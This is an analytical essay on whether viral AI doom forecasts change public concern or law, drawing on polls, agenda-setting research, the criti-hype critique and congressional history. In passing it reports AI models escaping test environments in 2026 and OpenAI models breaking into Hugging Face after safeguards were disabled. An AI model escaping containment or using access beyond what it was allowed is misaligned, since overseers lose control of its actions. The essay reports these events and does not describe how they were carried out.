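Mueller's essay supports the case for restraint less than it first seems to. He expects few people to notice if humanity is still here in a decade, and in that case K would be small. His examples also show frightening forecasts repeatedly attracting new audiences. *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear annihilation, was a bestseller in 1982, after nearly four decades without the predicted war. Perhaps Morgenthau lost standing as a forecaster without silencing others or ending public worry about nuclear weapons.

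The list is also flawed as evidence that AI is safe. It contains only prophecies that failed, and some may have failed because people listened. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", but warnings might contribute to that decision.

### In the fable, the wolf comes

Accusing someone of "crying wolf" is an odd way to call a warning baseless, because in the story a wolf does come, and the villagers lose their flock by ignoring the boy the one time he is right. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a retelling posted on a web forum, the boy honestly shouts each time that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. Everyone comes on the first day, some people come on the second, and nobody comes on the third, when the wolf eats them all. The retelling's moral is that people should expect many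 false alarms before a rare catastrophe, and that these are only weak evidence that it won't happen.

If the boy who cries wolf is right that each warning has a 5% chance of coming true, he will still raise ten false alarms in a row about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If the true chance is only 1%, he will do so about 90% of the time. Ten misses are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower estimate. If he had claimed a 50% chance each time, ten straight misses would have had a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the villagers would have been right to stop trusting his numbers. A run of misses should therefore reduce trust in a confident forecaster far more than in a cautious one.

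Forecasters have to plan for how people will respond to warnings, even if people ought to respond differently. One reader of the parable of the boy who cried wolf compared the boy to a car alarm, which everyone ignores because it goes off too easily. The same reader noted that many people are issuing warnings about AI, each giving a different probability. If the public will act on only a few warnings, it makes sense for forecasters to save theirs for the strongest signs of danger. But waiting is sensible only if those signs get clearer as the danger approaches and there will still be time to act.

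## Two dissenting views: little effect, and effect in the industry's favour

Research on how issues reach legislators suggests that a prediction seen by tens of millions of people usually has little effect on laws. Defenders and critics of dramatic forecasts both assume that such a prediction matters a great deal, either because it prompts laws or because it makes people trust later warnings less. Another group of writers thinks that warnings do have an effect, but one that benefits AI companies.

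### The view that forecasts change little

On this view, incidents, organised interests and the legislative calendar determine which laws pass. A viral forecast at most gives politicians an occasion to talk about AI, and they would have passed much the same laws without it.

Kingdon, who introduced the idea of the policy window, doubted that news coverage often changes what government works on. After interviewing political insiders, he wrote that examples of media importance were "fairly rare" and that the media mostly report what government is already doing. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) quotes him and reviews 19 studies on whether coverage changes politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong effect, and four found hardly any.

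Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. According to Walgrave and Van Aelst, everyone who found a strong effect had measured symbolic agendas, such as speeches, press releases and hearings. Researchers who studied substantial agendas, meaning laws, budgets and administrative changes, found much weaker effects. A president can comment on the news the same day, but a new budget needs votes and agreements, and often an agency to spend the money.

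Congress in September 2026 seems to fit this pattern. Politicians talked about AI a great deal in the week after Coxon's thread, but Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill that Thune and Klobuchar were working on built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress. The main House proposal, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was also older than the thread. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft in June. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

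Organised interests were also spending heavily. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it was struggling, and groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of money. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts midterm spending at $44.4 million by AI safety and populist groups and $27.9 million by their opponents. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election result could bring a federal standard. If it does, people who think forecasts change little will credit the voters and the money. But forecasts may have frightened some donors into giving, and spending records don't show why they gave.

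AI could be an exception. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect coverage to have more influence on new issues, where politicians have no settled position, and on issues that people can't observe directly. Extinction from AI is both new and impossible to observe directly. But they also cite an argument that strong effects require the media to concentrate on one issue, describe it in similar terms and keep covering it. Commentators disagreed almost immediately about whether the danger Coxon warned of was real.

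The best evidence against this view would be a binding law or a large budget that followed a viral forecast, when no similar bill existed beforehand and no incident or change of majority could explain it. Hearings would not count, because people who hold this view already expect them. *AI 2027* offers a cleaner test than the Coxon thread, since it came out more than a year before the escapes of summer 2026. Researchers could also compare drafts of a pending bill from before and after a forecast. If the sponsors added strict duties they had previously rejected, and gave the forecast as their reason, then the forecast changed the bill's content and did not just provide an occasion to act.

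Timing makes the test harder. Suppose a forecast leads Congress to pass a safety law in 2027 that it would otherwise have passed in 2030. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, most of the law's value comes from having passed early, even though someone could still say that the forecast was only the occasion for a law that was coming anyway.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the seller's account of what a product can do and disagrees only about whether that is good.

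*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, argues that warnings about how powerful such products are support the makers' claim that they work. In 2021, for example, Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion recognition systems could help governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A law based on that warning might protect people from the police while encouraging sales in other sectors, where people have no protection.

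Jones uses the word slightly differently, for companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to promote them, whereas Vinsel applies it to critics, who may have nothing to sell.

In either sense, the charge is strongest when the product doesn't work as advertised. That is harder to argue about the most capable AI systems, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the company because its engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't make the models less capable.

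People who call extinction warnings criti-hype tend to treat three claims as one, though any of them could be true without the others: that the warnings advertise AI's power, that they lead to rules that favour the biggest companies, and that they draw attention away from present harms.

### Doom as advertising

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) accepts that the risks may be real but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and investors will want an extraordinarily powerful technology for that price. A warning that AI could end civilisation implies that it is powerful enough to do routine office work too, presumably including answering email.

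In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He says technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. As a result, he says, interviewers defer to insiders. He finds it odd that a junior researcher caused such a panic by repeating warnings that others had made for years.

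One reply is that some of the people giving these warnings, like Coxon, no longer work for the companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. But this only answers an accusation of bad faith, and Ball accepts that Coxon was sincere. Serazio's argument is about how audiences respond, so testing it requires evidence about audiences.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans about AI before and after giving them extracts from articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But there was little or no change in a combined measure of whether AI would match or replace human workers and whether people would prefer it to a human doctor or teacher, and the data favoured "no change" by a factor of about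 seven. If warnings of catastrophe promoted AI by making it seem powerful, those answers should have moved in AI's favour.

This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and the results for the individual questions were inconclusive. Investors may also react differently from the public. Lennard (2026) notes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell during the September panic. Share prices fall for many reasons, but a successful sales pitch would more likely have raised them.

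The companies' own marketing also counts against the claim. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Those he describes show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters, so the companies apparently don't expect fear to attract customers. People who believe the warnings may decide that nobody should be selling such a product, as *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues in Current Affairs.

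### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Jones suspects it when AI companies call for regulation, because new rules raise costs and can hold back rivals. If a required safety test cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

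The bills of 2026 support this suspicion only in part. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, a requirement that would not apply to most start-ups. However, it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models. A company might accept some federal rules in exchange for not having to deal with many different state laws.

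Alarm could also lead to rules that the companies write themselves. A week after Coxon's thread, Speaker Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate". According to Roll Call, Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first. Congress could then turn some of them into law.

But if alarm reliably produced laws that suited AI companies, the industry would have little reason to spend so much fighting regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political money from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them. Gage lists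 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the main donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that started with $100 million. Its backers say that regulation entrenches incumbents. If so, Brockman was helping to fight rules that would benefit OpenAI, which is an incumbent.

This doesn't settle the matter, because companies want different things and may oppose strict rules but welcome weak ones. Leading the Future's backers want a single federal law to replace state laws. Checking for capture therefore requires reading the text of a bill, especially for whether a regulator could stop a release and what would happen to stricter state laws.

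### Present harms

Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who thinks that claims about existential threats may conveniently hide real dangers, intentionally or not. Ball lists fraud and deepfakes among those dangers. Lennard finds it suspicious that chief executives began talking about extinction just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines.

This complaint dates back at least to the 2023 open letters. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and asks why people shouldn't care about both future and present risks.

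Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although individuals seem able to worry about both, a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for fraud.

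*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the evidence on public and political attention and finds little support for the claim that discussion of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. Attention to immediate harms had not fallen, and in some cases it had grown alongside that discussion.

Events in autumn 2026 support the same conclusion. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, Hashim and Irwin reported. In November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, by Gage's count. Officials might have done more about present harms without the extinction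 debate, but the debate did little to distract from those harms.

### Where the four views part

The disagreement between the four views comes down to five questions:

- Does public belief move? Defenders of dramatic forecasts need voters, or at least officials, to take the danger more seriously for long enough to act. People who see doom as advertising expect something else, a stronger belief in what AI can do.
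- Does law follow? People who think forecasts change little expect speeches and hearings but no binding laws that would not have passed anyway. If laws do follow, critics of the industry will ask whom they benefit.
- Does a miss cost trust? Marcus thinks the cost is high, and the case for speaking early depends on its being low. If most people barely notice forecasts, a miss may do little damage, but a forecast would also do little good.
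- Who decides what is a miss? A forecaster can point to a stated probability, while an opponent can point to the year in a title. The public may hear only the opponent.
- Can wording change the result? If a careful forecast can attract as much attention as a dramatic one, defenders and critics of viral forecasts could both get most of what they want. It would not satisfy those who object to criti-hype, because even a cautious estimate of extinction risk repeats the claim that AI is, or soon will be, immensely powerful.

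## Whether viral moments change public concern about AI

In the spring of 2026 Americans were about as worried that AI would wipe out humanity as they had been three years earlier, just after the pause letter. Their concern had dropped in between and then recovered, and the viral forecasts only partly explain that pattern. Pollsters found a lot of fear after Coxon's thread in September 2026, but they worded their questions so differently that it is hard to tell how much of it was new. Few voters put AI among the issues they cared about most.

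### One question over three years

The best evidence on trends comes from a question that YouGov has repeated since 2023. The first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), asked how concerned Americans were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Interviews | Concerned | People asked | Viral moment since the last reading |
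|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 | Pause letter (March 2023) |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 | None |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 | None |
| March 2025 | 37% | | None |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 | *AI 2027* (April 2025) |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 | None |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | | Coxon thread (8 September), in the same month |

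If moderates were between liberals and conservatives in September 2026, the national figure was between 44% and 61%. That range is consistent with anything from no change since April to a large rise.

The 46% from April 2023 has no earlier figure to compare it with, so we can't tell from it whether the pause letter raised concern. The extinction statement came out that May. When YouGov asked again in November, concern had slipped to 43%, so any rise the statement caused had gone within six months.

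By the end of 2024 concern had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publication for marketers. That is 10 points below April 2023, too large a drop to put down to chance. By April 2026 concern was back at 45% (YouGov, 2026). Downs's attention cycle would predict the drop, since people lose interest in a problem when nothing much happens. Critics of dramatic forecasts could also see it as an early cry-wolf effect, because people had heard that AI might end the world and no catastrophe had followed. The recovery fits lost interest better than disbelief, because people who have stopped believing warnings should be hard to alarm again. It is a weak test, though, because neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement had set a date that could pass without the predicted harm.

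The strongest evidence that a viral forecast raised concern is the rise from 37% to 43% in 2025, because *AI 2027* came out between the March and June readings. Other figures in YouGov (2025) suggest that the scenario was not the main cause. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June, so almost half of the increase came before the scenario was published. Between March and June, people also grew more worried about problems that have little to do with the scenario. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about people spending less time face to face rose from 41% to 46%.

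The scenario's audience was also small compared with the six-point rise. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, while six percentage points of the adult population is roughly 16 million. Podcasts and press coverage reached many more people, but they would have had to be remarkably persuasive to explain the rise. It seems more likely that Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general and that fear of extinction rose along with their other worries.

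### What the series cannot show

The polls are too small to detect a modest effect. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for its April 2026 poll. Comparing two polls of that size means combining both margins:

√(3.8² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.4 points

The change from 43% in June 2025 to 45% in April 2026 is well within the range of sampling error and may not reflect any real change. The rise from 37% to 43% is only just outside that range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift, the company would need about 7,200 people in each poll, more than six times its usual sample. A viral post could easily worry several million people without causing a detectable change in these polls.

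Critics of the first poll objected to the order of its questions. Before asking about extinction, the interviewers had asked whether AI would become more intelligent than people and whether researchers should pause some of their work, and the question about a pause mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". When YouGov repeated the poll a few days later, it dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about a pause later and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It also didn't ask people how concerned they were if they thought it impossible that AI would end humanity. The result was again 46%. The order therefore probably mattered less than the critics thought, although YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

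The second poll also provides context for the 46%. Two thirds of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, 53% were concerned about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons alone, so not everyone answered consistently. Apparently some people feel concerned about a cause only when an interviewer names it.

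In April 2026 the extinction question was the last of the 30 that the company published. Respondents had already been asked about the spread of propaganda, the power of surveillance states, the creation of harmful weapons and other possible results of AI. Those earlier questions may have raised the 45% figure.

"Concerned" is ambiguous too. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks it likely may feel resigned. A forecast that persuaded both to raise their estimates substantially might not change how concerned either says they are.

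The samples also changed, from all adults in the first poll to adult citizens in most later ones. They come from an opt-in panel, whose members sign themselves up to take surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left such polls out of a comparison of AI surveys because they can be badly biased. His example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel recruited at random, 3% agreed. Such bias distorts a trend less than a single figure if it stays about the same from one poll to the next.

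Long gaps between polls are probably the biggest problem. A post that scared people for three weeks would not show up in a series with one or two polls a year. Polling from April 2023 weakly suggests that opinion can settle quickly. Just after the pause letter, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause. In a second poll about a week later, 61% of those who got the same wording supported it. Only about a third of the 1,000 respondents saw that wording, so the margin of error is around 6 points and the drop may be partly noise.

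Finally, many other things were making Americans dislike AI. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether people feel more concerned or more excited about its growing use. Roser reports that concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one (52% to 9%) in June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found that excitement had dropped in every age group. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over a similar period.

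Familiarity with AI might also affect concern. In the second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never did. If using AI makes people more worried, concern would have risen as the tools spread, with or without viral forecasts. But worried people may just pay more attention to AI.

### Testing headlines in an experiment

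An experiment avoids the problem of other news because all its participants are exposed to the same outside events. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. Participants saw one of three kinds of news headlines: those presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, those describing its immediate effects on society, such as biased systems, or those emphasizing its benefits.

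Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about AI's present harms. Participants were much more concerned about those harms than about extinction.

These findings support the first step in the argument for dramatic forecasts. Another headline can still affect people, despite their existing views and any fatigue with the subject. The findings also suggest that the public still responded to new warnings after hearing earlier ones, although the experiments did not compare people who remembered a failed forecast with people who didn't.

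Survey experiments measure opinions soon after people read something, but a forecaster needs the effect to last until a legislator notices. Participants also saw the headlines as part of the experiment, whereas someone scrolling through X might skip Coxon's thread, or read it and then see President Trump call the danger a hoax. Experiments on individuals also leave out the discussion among friends and colleagues that makes a post viral. That discussion could make the real effect larger than the one in the experiment.

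### The polls after the Coxon thread

Pollsters asked Americans about AI several times in the three weeks after the thread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico by the research company Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out on 18 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a telephone survey.

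| Poll | Date in September | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| CBS News | 18 (published) | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

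The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% in April is a poor measure of how much the thread raised concern, because the two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will end the human race. The answer options matter too. In April, 18% of people told YouGov they were not sure, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Leaving out those who were unsure raises the April figure to about 54%, which closes a third of the gap without any change in opinion.

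Earlier polls confirm that the results depend heavily on wording. In October 2025, almost a year before the thread, 53% of Americans said in a Yahoo News survey that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll from May and June 2026 in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. It is very unlikely that half of the people who believed this changed their minds within eight months and then changed them back by September. A change in wording can apparently move the figure more than any viral post is likely to.

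Quinnipiac repeated one question from before the thread. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September 53% did, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. The answers barely changed despite a thread with more than 100 million views and a summer of escapes from test environments. That is evidence against the idea that September changed how Americans feel about AI in general. It is weaker evidence about concern over extinction, because someone could become convinced that AI might kill everyone in 2030 and still find it useful in daily life.

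YouGov's headline on the Economist poll, which described concerns as "rising quickly", suggests the opposite. Both results could be right if people came to see the risks as more serious without changing their expectations for daily life. Concern may also have risen in Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after that week's warnings. But a rise during September could have come from the thread, the incidents, or company leaders' calls for a slowdown in the same weeks.

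Polls in October found that Americans were still gloomy about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% gave that answer to AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In an Ipsos survey of 9–13 October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", according to Roser. These questions cover the pace of AI and its overall effect, so they can't show whether fear of extinction rose in September or fell again by mid-October. Repeating the extinction question every month would settle this at little cost.

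In the September Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% agreed with the criti-hype charge that these leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. After more than three years of prominent warnings, the people giving them had kept more credibility than Marcus's fear of a boy-who-cried-wolf effect might suggest. However, the deadlines in the best-known forecasts had not yet passed, so the poll could not really test that fear.

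People can also believe that an executive is sincerely afraid of AI without trusting that executive to be in charge of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The thread also had little room to increase support for regulation. In April 2026, before Coxon posted it, 75% of Americans already wanted AI to be more regulated, but Congress had not passed such rules. In late September, 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The questions differ, so the 11-point gap may not reflect a change in opinion. A lack of public support, at least as measured by polls, was probably not what kept Congress from acting.

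Not everyone was worried about the same thing as Coxon, either. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. A law aimed at misuse might satisfy the larger group without doing much about AI that escapes human control.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about human extinction from AI, at 42% and 45% respectively, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

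This partisan divide predates Coxon's thread. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked a slightly different question and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about any technology ending the human race. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap may have widened after the thread, but these questions are too different to measure that.

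The apparent size of the partisan gap depends on the level of concern a poll measures. In the Economist poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Perhaps many Republicans accept that there is a danger but consider it less urgent. The comparison is rough, since one poll divides people by party and the other by how they voted.

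Liberals may have become more worried about AI because people take cues from politicians they trust. Trump has made AI development a national priority and played down the danger, which gives his supporters a reason to worry less and his opponents a reason to worry more. Liberals may also have grown more hostile to technology companies for other reasons, and so become readier to believe the worst about their products. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a viral forecast would raise concern mainly among people who already dislike the industry.

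If alarm about AI is concentrated in one party, it may do less to open a policy window than the national average suggests, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which usually means votes from both parties. It could even do harm if opposing AI rules became a way for Republicans to show loyalty. That had not happened as of September 2026. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters agreed that AI was good enough already and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. A Republican senator who wanted to slow AI down would have had support from many of their own voters.

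### Worry without priority

Legislators pay attention to the issues people vote on, and the case for viral forecasts looks much weaker there. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

By subtraction, about 2% of voters (1% to 3%, allowing for rounding) both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably end humanity therefore ranked two other issues higher. Of the 6% who ranked AI highly, about two thirds did not think extinction was likely, and were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs or data centres. Politicians seeking support from the voters who care most about AI might do better to talk about electricity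 bills than about extinction.

One explanation is that people don't really believe what they tell pollsters about extinction. Agreeing that it is likely commits them to nothing, and some will agree without having thought about it before. Their behaviour loosely fits this. In the Yahoo survey that found 53% expecting AI to destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, argues instead that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Most voters in the poll opposed banning automation, except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries where AI is already most common.

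The October polls show little sign that the Coxon thread, which appeared after The Argument's poll, turned a vague belief about AI into a priority for voters. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. People could choose as many issues as they liked, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the 6% in The Argument's poll. Still, a month after the most widely seen AI warning yet, about two thirds of adults did not count AI among the issues most important to their vote.

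Other pollsters found the same order of priorities. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top for Gallup's respondents. Among registered voters, 30% told Gallup that the construction of data centres was extremely important to their vote for Congress, against 47% for Iran. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that a record share of Americans named inflation as their most important issue in early October. The thread might have raised AI higher if voters had not been concerned about a war and rising prices, which is one more reason why a forecaster can't count on attention turning into votes.

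Gallup's "most important problem" poll is a stricter measure because people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The AI Futures Project forecast that AI would reach 4% in that poll in 2027. The forecasting site Metaculus asked a similar question about January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, and the combined estimate of 96 forecasters was 11.7%.

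Either figure would be a large increase. According to the Metaculus discussion, all technology issues together had been scoring under 0.5%, while immigration was at 14%, inflation at 9% and democracy at 5%. Reaching 4% would be at least an eightfold rise and put AI almost level with democracy, while 11.7% would put it ahead of inflation. Neither date has arrived, so it is too early to say which forecast is closer. But they show that the *AI 2027* team expected public concern to grow less than many other forecasters did, even if the AI systems it predicted were built.

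Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with Jain, worried that it would take "a crisis" to make AI a priority for voters. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had long found that most Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but they gave little idea of how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. If AI is similar, the quarter of voters who expect extinction and rank other issues higher could change their priorities quickly after a disaster. A forecast that seemed to have no effect on voters in 2026 might then influence how they understood the disaster, and a poll taken in the month after a viral post could not detect that.

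## Whether attention turns into law

By late November 2026, more than three years after the pause letter, Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Officials had held hearings, signed an international declaration, set up institutes to test models and drafted dozens of bills, and some had quoted the viral warnings in the process. But much of this work began before the warning that supposedly prompted it, and security incidents or rivalry with China often explain it at least as well as the warnings do.

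### 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

After the pause letter, no leading laboratory paused its training, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter had called for if laboratories did not pause.

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns. They promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a world summit. The final act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. This is probably the best evidence from 2023 that viral warnings lead to law. However, the European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, and governments were already discussing general-purpose AI before the letter. ChatGPT had also made the original draft look out of date. The letter may have influenced what went into a law that was coming anyway.

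The best-known hearing in Washington took place on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, quoted an old remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Three years later Blumenthal was asking for a vote on a bill about losing control of AI, so his view of the problem seems to have changed a great deal over those years.

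That same month Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that he was working on AI legislation with one other Democrat and two Republicans, according to DLA Piper's *Momentum builds for comprehensive bipartisan legislation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The group sold the effort more on competition with other countries than on the risk of extinction. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* describes the group as trying to repeat the success of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidised semiconductor factories and owed much to fear of falling behind China. Mike Rounds, one of the Republicans, wanted AI to be developed in the United States and wanted to make its development harder for the country's rivals.

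A year later the group published a roadmap, not a bill. Senator Amy Klobuchar praised it in her office's *Klobuchar Statement on Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Roadmap* and singled out elections, journalism, transparency in high-risk uses, and people's control over their own voice and likeness as priorities. In a later piece on Capitol Releases, she summed up the federal effort as "just concepts and bills, not laws".

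The extinction statement's influence is easier to trace outside Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, just before he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, although he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk. He had announced the summit eight days after the statement appeared, but he had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before it appeared, and they may have persuaded him in person. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

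President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share the results of safety tests. The order also had more than one influence. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and had come away more worried about AI. Frightening stories may well have helped bring about the order, but they weren't necessarily forecasts.

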